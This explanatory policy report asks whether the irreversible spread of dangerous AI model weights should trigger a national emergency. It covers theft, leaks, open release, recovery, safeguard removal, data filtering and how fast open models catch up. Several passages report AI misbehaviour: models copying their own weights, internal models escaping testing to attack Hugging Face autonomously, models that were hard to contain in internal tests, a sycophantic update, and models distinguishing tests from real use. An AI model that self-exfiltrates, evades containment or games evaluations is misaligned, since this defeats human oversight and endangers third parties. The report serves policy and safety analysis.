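# Irreversible spread of AI model weights as a trigger for a national emergency

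## What would it mean to treat the spread of model weights as an emergency?

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers set during its training. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has it and enough hardware can run the model. The developers of the strongest models mostly keep this file on computers they control, but a thief could copy it, an employee could leak it, or the developer could decide to publish it. If the model can help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, any copy outside the developer's control can too.

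A government preparing for dangerous AI must decide what event would justify emergency action. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats. It recommends that the government write plans for particular scenarios, with "red-lines" or "triggers" that activate each plan. The trigger could be proof that a model is dangerous, the escape of its weights, or actual harm. The escape of the weights is the least obvious choice, since nobody has been harmed at that point.

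### Weights and who controls them

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, considers the weights the part of an AI system most worth guarding because they contain the results of everything expensive about making it: the data, the computing power and the engineers' improvements to the method. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken by newer models. A thief who takes the finished weights avoids those costs. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of computing at less than half a cent for about 750 words of text, though running thousands of copies at once takes a great deal of hardware. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer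 it from them.

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or by connecting their own software. The weights never leave those servers, so the developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them, close accounts, correct a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. Some developers let a customer fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples, but this too happens on the developer's servers.

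An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify, such as Meta's Llama 4 or the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. The developer decides when to publish and under what licence, and can release a better version later, but cannot see how people use their copies or make them install the new version. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that users can remove this training far more easily when they have the weights, for instance by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples.

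The same paper describes the benefits of open release. Researchers can study a model closely, small companies and poorer countries can build on work they could not afford to repeat, and a hospital or law firm can keep sensitive data on its own machines. The paper concludes that these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous.

An emergency rule would therefore have to be limited to models with a dangerous capability, meaning one that could enable large-scale harm. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, gave a fairly concrete definition, which Wasil and colleagues reproduce. It covered models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or that can evade human control through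 deception.

### How weights spread

Proliferation is the passing of copies of a model's weights beyond the control of its developer. It can happen by four routes:

- Theft: an outsider breaks into the developer's systems, or an insider with access takes the file or helps someone else take it.
- Accidental leak: the weights get out without a break-in, for example because a partner who received a copy lets it slip.
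- Open release: the developer publishes the weights on purpose.
- Self-copying: the model itself transfers its weights to computers outside the developer's control.

Open release is common. Leaks are rarer, though RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly: a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They also reported that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Because a state that stole a model would also have little reason to announce it, the lack of confirmed thefts is not strong evidence of safety.

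Self-copying is different from the kind of escape reported in July 2026. That month Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure, and OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried it out. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes this as an escape from internal testing. But a model can get out of a test and attack another company while its weights stay where they were, in which case the weights have not proliferated and the developer can still shut the model down.

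Distillation, in which a company trains its own model to imitate the answers of a stronger one, is another borderline case. The company can collect those answers simply by sending a very large number of questions to a hosted model. US agencies have accused six China-based firms of doing this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation transfers some of the capability without copying the weights, so it falls outside proliferation as defined above. A government that cares mainly about who ends up with the capability may be dissatisfied with that definition.

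### Three triggers on one timeline

A capability trigger is a rule that allows emergency action once someone has shown that a model has a dangerous capability. A proliferation trigger allows it once the weights of a dangerous model have spread or are about to, even if no one has misused them yet. A damage trigger allows it only after serious harm has occurred. An invented model, Kestrel, shows how they differ.

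| Date | Event | Trigger met | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | The developer finishes training Kestrel. Nobody has yet tested its skill at cyberattack. | None | Use ordinary law: require tests, reports and better security |
| March | Tests show that Kestrel can find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations. | Capability | Halt further development, limit who may use Kestrel, lock down the weights, give software makers time to repair the flaws |
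| May | Intelligence officers learn that a foreign group has recruited one of the developer's employees to take the weights. | Proliferation (about to happen) | All of the above, plus cutting off the employee, isolating the data centre and confronting or disrupting the group |
| June | The weights get out anyway. | Proliferation (complete) | Control the developer's own copy, look for whoever holds the others, bargain with them or penalise them, hurry the repairs |
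| October | Attackers strip out Kestrel's safeguards and use it to black out a region. | Damage | Restore power, identify and punish the attackers, prepare for the next attack |

If the test in March turns out to be wrong, the government can lift the restrictions, and the harm is some months of lost use and an aggrieved developer. The May entry matters because a proliferation trigger that covers imminent spread gives the government one last chance to stop the weights from getting out. Wasil and colleagues put most of their hopes in this stage. In their theft scenario, a developer pauses work on a powerful model to build safeguards, and a foreign state takes the weights during the pause, probably with an insider's help. They suggest a security lockdown of the data centre, diplomacy with the suspected attacker and pre-emptive disruption of its cyber operations. They argue that once the weights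 are out, the government has few options left and may need the cooperation of everyone who holds a copy.

Nobody is harmed between June and October. A proliferation trigger lets the government use emergency powers during those four months, while a damage trigger limits it to ordinary ones. How much this difference matters depends largely on whether emergency powers would accomplish much in that time.

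Real events need not follow Kestrel's order. The attack on Hugging Face did damage without any known loss of weights, so a damage trigger can come before a proliferation trigger. Weights can also spread before anyone knows that the model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which means that testers could miss a dangerous capability until after release. In one scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, a company's tests reveal that its model could help make biological weapons, but its executives trust the safeguards and publish the weights. Within a few months, someone finds a cheap way to bypass the safeguards. A proliferation trigger would also have to work in cases like these, where control is lost before the danger is proven.

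The choice of trigger involves what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early risk entrenching measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed. They would generally act earliest under a capability trigger, later under a proliferation trigger and latest under a damage trigger. An advantage of the proliferation trigger is that it depends on an event with a date, whereas people can argue for months about what a test result means.

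### What a declaration of emergency does

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders declared on the US Senate floor that AI is a national emergency. As Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, this did not change the law, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act.

A formal declaration of emergency activates powers that Congress has already written into law. The June 2024 edition of the Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018) lists 150 of them. Under the 1976 Act, the president can use only the powers in those statutes he specifies, and Congress has a way to override him, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019).

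For AI, the most important of these statutes is probably the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which gives the president broad authority to regulate economic transactions after declaring an emergency. Casey and Rennack (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, place it at the centre of the modern US sanctions regime. The president can use it to freeze foreign-owned property and forbid dealings with the owners, but the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that it does not authorise tariffs. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government power over production, and lets it move its own orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue. This Act requires no declaration of emergency, but Congress must keep renewing it, and most of its authorities were due to lapse on 30 September 2026 unless extended (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization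 Act of 2026*).

All of these powers act on people, companies, money and goods, so a declaration does nothing to a file on a foreign server. It can only change how the government may treat those who hold the file, those who supply them with computing power, and those at home who need protection from them.

### The question

The proliferation trigger requires that a model have a dangerous capability and that copies of its weights have left the developer's control or are about to. The capability requirement excludes the release of harmless models, such as a translation model, and the requirement about weights distinguishes this trigger from the capability trigger. Neither requires a victim, an attack, or evidence that anyone intends an attack.

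American presidents already act on harm that has not happened. In August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment in the power grid, saying it could leave the grid open to sabotage, according to Raw Story's *Trump declares national emergency over 'extraordinary' threat in America's power grid* (2026). Two months earlier he had invoked the Defense Production Act for munitions after finding conditions that "may pose a direct threat" to national defence, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The proliferation trigger would therefore not be unusual in applying before anyone has been harmed.

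Treating the spread of model weights as an emergency may still be unwise. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of AI catastrophe threatens to normalise the use of emergency powers before any emergency occurs. That objection also applies to a capability trigger, probably with more force, since in that case the weights have not even moved. A defender of the proliferation trigger can reply, as a defender of the capability trigger cannot, that something has already happened and has removed choices the government had the day before. The strength of that reply depends on whether those choices are gone for good. If a government could find the stray copies or make them useless, the theft of a dangerous model would still be a grave crime, but there would be time to put it right.

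## Can copies of a model's weights be recovered or disabled?

Nobody has a reliable way to recover or disable every copy of a model's weights once the public can download them. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) states the same in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a set of test results.

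Both describe open release, but a government weighing emergency action may face a smaller loss, such as one stolen copy held by a group it can identify. Whether that loss is permanent depends on how easily the group can copy, run and hide the file, and keep it working without the developer's help.

### Copying and storing the file

Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model in the world when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its weights on 27 July 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). The model's description page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (here, the same as weights) in a 4-bit format. At half a byte each, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. The format also needs a scaling factor for each small block of weights, which brings the total to roughly 1.5 terabytes.

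A 2-terabyte portable drive fits in a coat pocket and holds all of this. The transfer takes about three hours and twenty minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection, which many households can buy, and twenty minutes over a data centre's connection at ten times that speed.

The size of the weights gives some protection before they get out. A developer whose servers mostly send out text can limit how much data leaves its network, and an unexplained transfer of more than a terabyte should set off an alarm. But those limits apply only to the developer's own network, so they don't stop anyone who has an outside copy from making more.

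Copying also leaves the original in place, so a thief may still have the data after the police recover a stolen drive, unlike with a stolen painting. The police still need to find out whether the thief connected the drive to another computer and could have made more copies.

### Running a copy

A thief who cannot run the model has gained little, so hardware is the most plausible remaining barrier. However, running a model takes much less hardware than training one. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, Barnett (2026) estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (specialised AI chips) to train, but only a few to run. Training means adjusting the weights repeatedly while the model works through trillions of words. Running the model only requires holding the finished weights in memory and doing one round of calculation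 for each fragment of text.

Kimi K3 fits this description. Its page lists one compatible server, a Dell machine whose eight Nvidia B300 chips together have enough memory for the whole model. K3 also takes less computation to run than its size suggests, since only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, under 4%, are used to produce each fragment of text. The rest must still be available, because the next fragment may need different ones.

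A server like this costs several hundred thousand dollars. Most individuals could not afford to buy one, and the price would slow down a small group with little money. A state, a company or a well-funded criminal organisation could buy one, and anyone else can try to rent the hardware by the hour. People can also shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely, though this reduces its quality.

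The developer's own supply of hardware also doesn't limit how widely others can use the model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were out, other companies could run the model on their own machines.

Hardware does limit how many copies of a model a group can run at once. A single server can run a modest number, which may be enough to plan one attack but not to probe thousands of networks simultaneously. This limit could matter a good deal for cyberattacks, but it offers little protection against biological weapons, because a group that needs technical advice may need only one copy.

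To contain a model that has spread, governments might try to control the hardware that could run it. Barnett thinks this would be far harder than controlling training. A government would have to monitor even small clusters of chips, and he considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

### Proving that a copy is gone

If the holder of a stolen model agrees to delete it, inspectors can watch someone wipe a drive, but they cannot tell from this whether other drives hold copies. To confirm that no copy remains, they would have to search every place where 1.5 terabytes could be stored, including places they do not know about.

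Even the developer's own copies are hard to account for. Barnett notes that ordinary training creates many copies, because developers spread the model across many chips and save it repeatedly. A tamper-proof log would help, but it would not prove that every copy was accounted for, because someone might extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, such as its power consumption. This would be easier for the developer than for an outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem.

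Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose control into three classes: reversible, difficult to reverse and almost impossible to reverse. He puts the release of a catastrophically dangerous model in the last class, along with secret theft. These are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, and he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to developing the most advanced AI. But people more sympathetic to open models agree with him about release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models can spread "quickly and irreversibly", and one of them works at Hugging Face, whose business is hosting such models.

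Barnett also considers the development of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse, even if nobody releases it. The reason is again that a state that trained such a model and then deleted it could not prove the deletion to its rivals. This is a problem for defenders of the proliferation trigger, because part of the irreversible loss seems to happen before any weights spread.

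The two losses are different, though. A developer that has kept good control of its weights can delete them and be fairly confident they are gone, even if a foreign government is not. It can also keep them and decide later whether to delete them. After a theft, the developer's government has to rely on someone else's word that the weights have been deleted, as the foreign government did before.

### Updates and remote shutdown

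Developers can routinely disable a model remotely if they host it, but they may be unable to disable a copy they cannot recover. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could not reverse that release.

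Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer loses all the controls it has over a hosted model once people download the weights. A phone company can update a phone because the phone regularly contacts the company's servers and installs what it receives. A file of weights can't do this by itself, because it is a long list of numbers that does nothing until someone loads it into a program. The holder chooses that program and can run it on a computer with no internet connection.

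A developer could try to limit the use of stolen copies in advance, for example by training the model to stop giving useful answers after a certain date or without a password. But this behaviour would be stored in the weights, so whoever held them could try to train it away. Encryption is a better defence, because a thief can't run an encrypted model without the key, which the developer can keep safe or destroy. This works only if the developer encrypted the weights before the theft and the thief did not reach them while they were in use, when the chips normally need them in readable form. A government therefore has reason to find out exactly what was taken before declaring an emergency.

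### Whether the safeguards travel with the weights

The spread of a dangerous model would matter less if every copy kept the developer's safeguards, but some safeguards are separate from the weights. Developers of hosted models often run filters that read each request and answer and block the harmful ones. A thief who takes only the weights does not get these filters. A developer can publish filters along with an open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues note that users can trivially switch them off.

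A copied model keeps its trained refusals, but fine-tuning can remove them, because the training that produced them tends to leave the underlying knowledge in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that found fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do, and that a little more fine-tuning brings the hidden ability back. According to Casper and colleagues, people have made thousands of versions of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

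Moonshot can fix weak safeguards in Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on its own service but not in anyone else's copy. It had promised to publish the model's weights by 4 November 2026. On 9 November the research organisation FAR.AI published its tests of the safeguards. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model gave harmful help in response to 0.3% of direct requests, and up to 99.4% of requests once the researchers bypassed the safeguards. The bypass worked for chemical, biological and cyber threats.

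#### Removing the knowledge before training

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). They trained one model on the full data and, for others, first removed documents related to biological threats. A program searched for suspicious terms, and in one version a second AI model then screened the documents that contained two or more of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

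The researchers then tested the models on questions about biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. In the harder format, where a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. In other subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

For weights that have spread, the more important test was whether someone could put the missing knowledge back. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over 10,000 steps (each a small adjustment of the weights), which took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the material throughout, whereas earlier research had consistently undone other protections within several hundred steps. One alternative method, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics after training, quickly stopped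 working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

Filtering did not stop a model from making good use of a passage that contained the answer when the researchers supplied one. Adding the scrambling method helped, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. That is reasonable for isolated facts, but less convincing for a capable model that can combine many passages and work out what to do next. The models in this experiment were far too weak to test that, with about one four-hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K3.

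Later results are mixed. Casper and colleagues, in a review with the same two lead authors, report that other researchers also reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering. But a group that tried one form of filtering on gpt-oss found it ineffective. The review suggests that filtering works best when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language. It is still unknown whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

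Cyberattack is a particularly hard case because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the older K3 solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

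*Deep Ignorance* used a different method. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, so the cuts presumably affected only what the new training added, and K3 had already learned a good deal. K3's safeguards also allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December, AISI found that on three simulated networks built for testing attacks, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a hosted model that Anthropic released in June.

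Filtering training data could still be valuable because it is the only safeguard here that has survived serious attempts to remove it, at least in small models and for biology. But it has to happen before training, and a developer that expects to keep its model hosted may have good reasons to leave the knowledge in, such as making it available to vaccine researchers. A successfully filtered model lacks the dangerous capability that a proliferation trigger requires, but if filtering failed or nobody tried it, developers cannot use it to fix copies that have already spread.

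### The LLaMA leak of 2023

The best-known leak of a major model, that of Meta's LLaMA, shows how these difficulties combine. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta approved them case by case under a licence that forbade commercial use. This arrangement fell between hosting the model and releasing it openly, and it depended on every recipient keeping the weights private.

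On 3 March, a week after the announcement, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent link that let anyone download the weights. A torrent has no central server. Each person who downloads the file can also send pieces of it to others, so the number of sources grows as more people download it, and no single company can take the file down. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

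Meta sent takedown requests to sites including GitHub and Hugging Face. One request targeted a small program that downloaded the weights for the user. Some of the most convenient sources disappeared, but the torrent kept working. Within days of the leak, a programmer had published software that could run the smallest version of the model on a laptop.

The requests and the licence did influence people who wanted to stay within the law. Some academic groups that improved on LLaMA published only the numerical difference between their version and Meta's, so that users would still need the original weights. The requests and the licence seem unlikely to deter anyone planning an attack. In July 2023 Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

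LLaMA did not pose the kind of danger this report covers, and Meta could not draw on emergency powers. A government could have acted faster and imposed heavier penalties, but it would still have had to identify downloaders in many countries within the first few days. Those who had already saved the file could have kept it offline.

### What can still be undone at each degree of spread

Recovery is most likely when the weights have a single known holder. In the best case, the police arrest an employee who is carrying the only stolen drive, then examine the drive and the employee's computers and find no sign of another copy. The government cannot be certain that none exists, but it may be confident enough to treat the weights as recovered. Recovery is harder in the invented Kestrel theft, because the holder is a foreign group outside the government's reach. If a foreign state has the weights,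 the government probably cannot get them back or check a promise to delete them. It may still be able to prevent further spread, and the foreign state may also want to prevent it, because a stolen model is worth more to a state whose rivals do not have it.

Barnett says that authorities might be able to stop further spread if the weights have reached only a limited group rather than thousands of downloaders, but that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made more copies.

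The chance that a copy survives rises quickly with the number of holders. If the authorities reach every holder, and each has an independent 5% chance of secretly keeping a copy, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, where *n* is the number of holders.

| Holders | Chance that at least one copy survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | over 99% |

The 5% figure is invented, and members of a criminal group would not decide independently. But if one surviving copy is enough to cause a disaster, even an operation that recovers nearly every copy fails once there are several dozen holders. If the danger instead grows with the number of people who have the model, recovering most of the copies is still worthwhile.

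Once the public has downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recover every copy. Authorities can make the model less convenient to obtain, and Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much less accessible when the main services stop offering it. This could discourage casual users and delay newcomers, especially with a file as large as Kimi K3's, but it does not affect existing copies.

However, copies take time to spread after a public release. If a developer published a model of that size by mistake and the host removed it within an hour, someone with a gigabit home connection would have downloaded less than a third of the file. A data centre with the faster connection could have downloaded all of it three times. The host's records might show which accounts had finished downloading, and the authorities could then try to identify the small group of people with copies. They would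 lose that chance as soon as anyone in the group posted the file elsewhere.

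## How much does the spread matter if others will soon have the same capability?

Even if nobody can recall a stolen model, the theft may change little if anyone will soon be able to download one that is just as good. Uren (2026) made this argument in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The article concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Uren wrote that open-weight models had caught up with it by June. In the week of the article, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had urged organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren took them to believe that nobody could keep such abilities from people who would misuse them any longer.

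If he is right, a theft only brings forward what would have happened anyway, and a government that declares an emergency over it is reacting to a difference of a few months. This is the most serious objection to the proliferation trigger, because someone can accept that the spread is irreversible and still deny that it matters much. The strength of the objection depends on how many months the difference is and what people could do in that time.

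### How quickly open models catch up

The catch-up gap is the time until an openly available model matches the model in question. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates it from an index that scores the general ability of older and newer models on one scale. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) had done at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the gap was about three months.

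This figure grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. It was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. That number is more useful for judging a theft, because someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its launch day would have had it for 64 days before the public could download an equal model. Kimi K3 came out 95 days after the closed model it matched, and DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days after its closed equivalent.

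Open models seem to be further behind in hacking. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months, based on an index that combines the results of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare this with two OpenAI models: GPT-5.4, released in March, which scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, which scored 162. They advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the gap at its release was nearer to four or five months.

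Several other groups have made estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an average for general ability in early 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. AISI gave it 70 short hacking tasks, then had it attack simulated networks by itself from start to finish. One of those attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the US government's tests of the same model. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks (standard tests), eight of which have private questions.

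| Source | What it compared | Catch-up gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | about 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Complete attacks | just under 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
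| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

It is unclear from these figures whether open models lag more in hacking than in general, since CAISI found the reverse. The difference between public and private benchmarks is more informative, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes it look more capable than it is. The real gap may therefore be longer than the headline figures. If a leading model were stolen on its launch day, four to ten months seems a fair range for how long open models would take to match its dangerous capabilities, though most of the evidence is about hacking.

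AISI put the gap in hacking at six to ten months through most of 2025. In December 2026, it found that the shorter gap it had measured in July had broadly held. Distillation may be one reason the gap narrowed. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspect it was used to train GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

### Models that only their developers have

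All of these estimates measure from a closed model's public release, but a thief could steal the model before then. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely.

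Anonymous sources may exaggerate, but some of the evidence is public. Mills points out that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years.

An internal model is not always so far ahead. In August Anthropic described "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and other work but which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the model brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller one than the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

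The catch-up gap for an internal model is roughly the developer's private lead plus the time open-weight developers usually take to match public models. If a model is four months ahead of anything public (an invented figure), and open-weight developers need another six months to match what is public, a thief has a ten-month lead. The lead could be longer because rivals cannot learn from the answers of a model that has no outside users.

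The thief would also get a model that its developer had not yet made safe enough to release. For these reasons, the theft of an internal model would probably matter more than the published estimates suggest. Outsiders cannot say how much more because they do not know what internal models the companies have.

### What defenders can do with the time

In 2025 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, introduced the idea of an "adaptation buffer". The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Helen Toner* describes this as the time between when an AI capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that using these buffers well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep the technology from spreading.

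*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and that it also hinders beneficial uses. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* notes that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those efforts could work only because a bomb needs a physical material, enriched uranium, whereas model weights can be copied without any comparable ingredient.

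Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows how defenders can use a head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3, which could also build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) on its own.

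Toner's argument weighs against trying to hold a capability back for good, but theft is still harmful because a society that relies on the buffer loses it when someone steals the model. If the theft happens before the developer has told anyone about the capability, there may be no buffer at all. A supporter of the proliferation trigger can therefore agree with Toner about how to use the time and treat losing it as the reason to act.

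#### Would a leak of Mythos have been a disaster?

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration rather than a new order of risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same capability threshold, and over a month after its release there was little public sign that much had changed.

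A wave of critical software vulnerabilities followed, which people called "Black October". At the end of that month, Lambert still largely stood by his claim, but he was nervous about it and conceded that "fine" understated the trouble for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. He also noted that an exploit is only one step in an attack. A hacker with an exploit for the Firefox browser, for example, still has to get people to visit a website that uses it.

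A problem with his comparison is that defenders had already been working with Mythos Preview for about four months when GLM-5.3 came out. In April, those 10,000 vulnerabilities would still have been open to an attacker with Mythos. The weeks after GLM-5.3's release may have been quiet partly because the head start worked, so they are weak evidence about what would have happened without one.

However, a head start in finding flaws protects users only once they receive the fixes, and until then a published fix can show attackers where to look. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the delay between Mozilla publishing a fix for Firefox and users receiving it. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from published fixes to the flaws behind them and built attacks on six recent releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A user who merely loaded the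 attacker's page could have lost files and saved passwords.

### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a more general test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask about marginal risk, which is the danger an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology, such as a search engine. The analyst specifies the threat, then estimates how large the risk and how good the defences would be without open models. The analyst must then give evidence of what open models add, assess how easily society could defend itself against the addition, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to earlier research on misuse, they found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

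The test was designed for open release, but it also applies to theft. If an open-weight model can already do every dangerous thing that a stolen model can, the theft adds almost nothing to the public danger, however much the developer loses. Without such a test, a government could declare an emergency over a stolen model when anyone can already download an equally dangerous one for free.

The result depends on the baseline, however. We can measure how a stolen model compares with what the public can download today, but comparing it with what will be available in six months requires a forecast that depends partly on what companies choose to publish. If every developer publishes because it expects its rivals to, together they can cause the spread that each considered inevitable.

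Small additions can also accumulate. In October, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index was GLM-5.3, which scored 160, while the best closed models scored 171. If a regulator let anyone publish a model that scored no more than three points above the best open one, four successive releases could take open models past 171, though none would add much by itself. This is a good reason not to use marginal risk as the only test for open release. It is a weaker objection to using the test for a single theft, where the government wants to know how much one event has changed.

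### How many months of exposure a theft adds

Let *g* be the catch-up gap and *d* the defence time, or how long society needs to protect itself against the capability, both measured in months from the day of the theft. Society is exposed whenever attackers have the capability and the defences are not ready.

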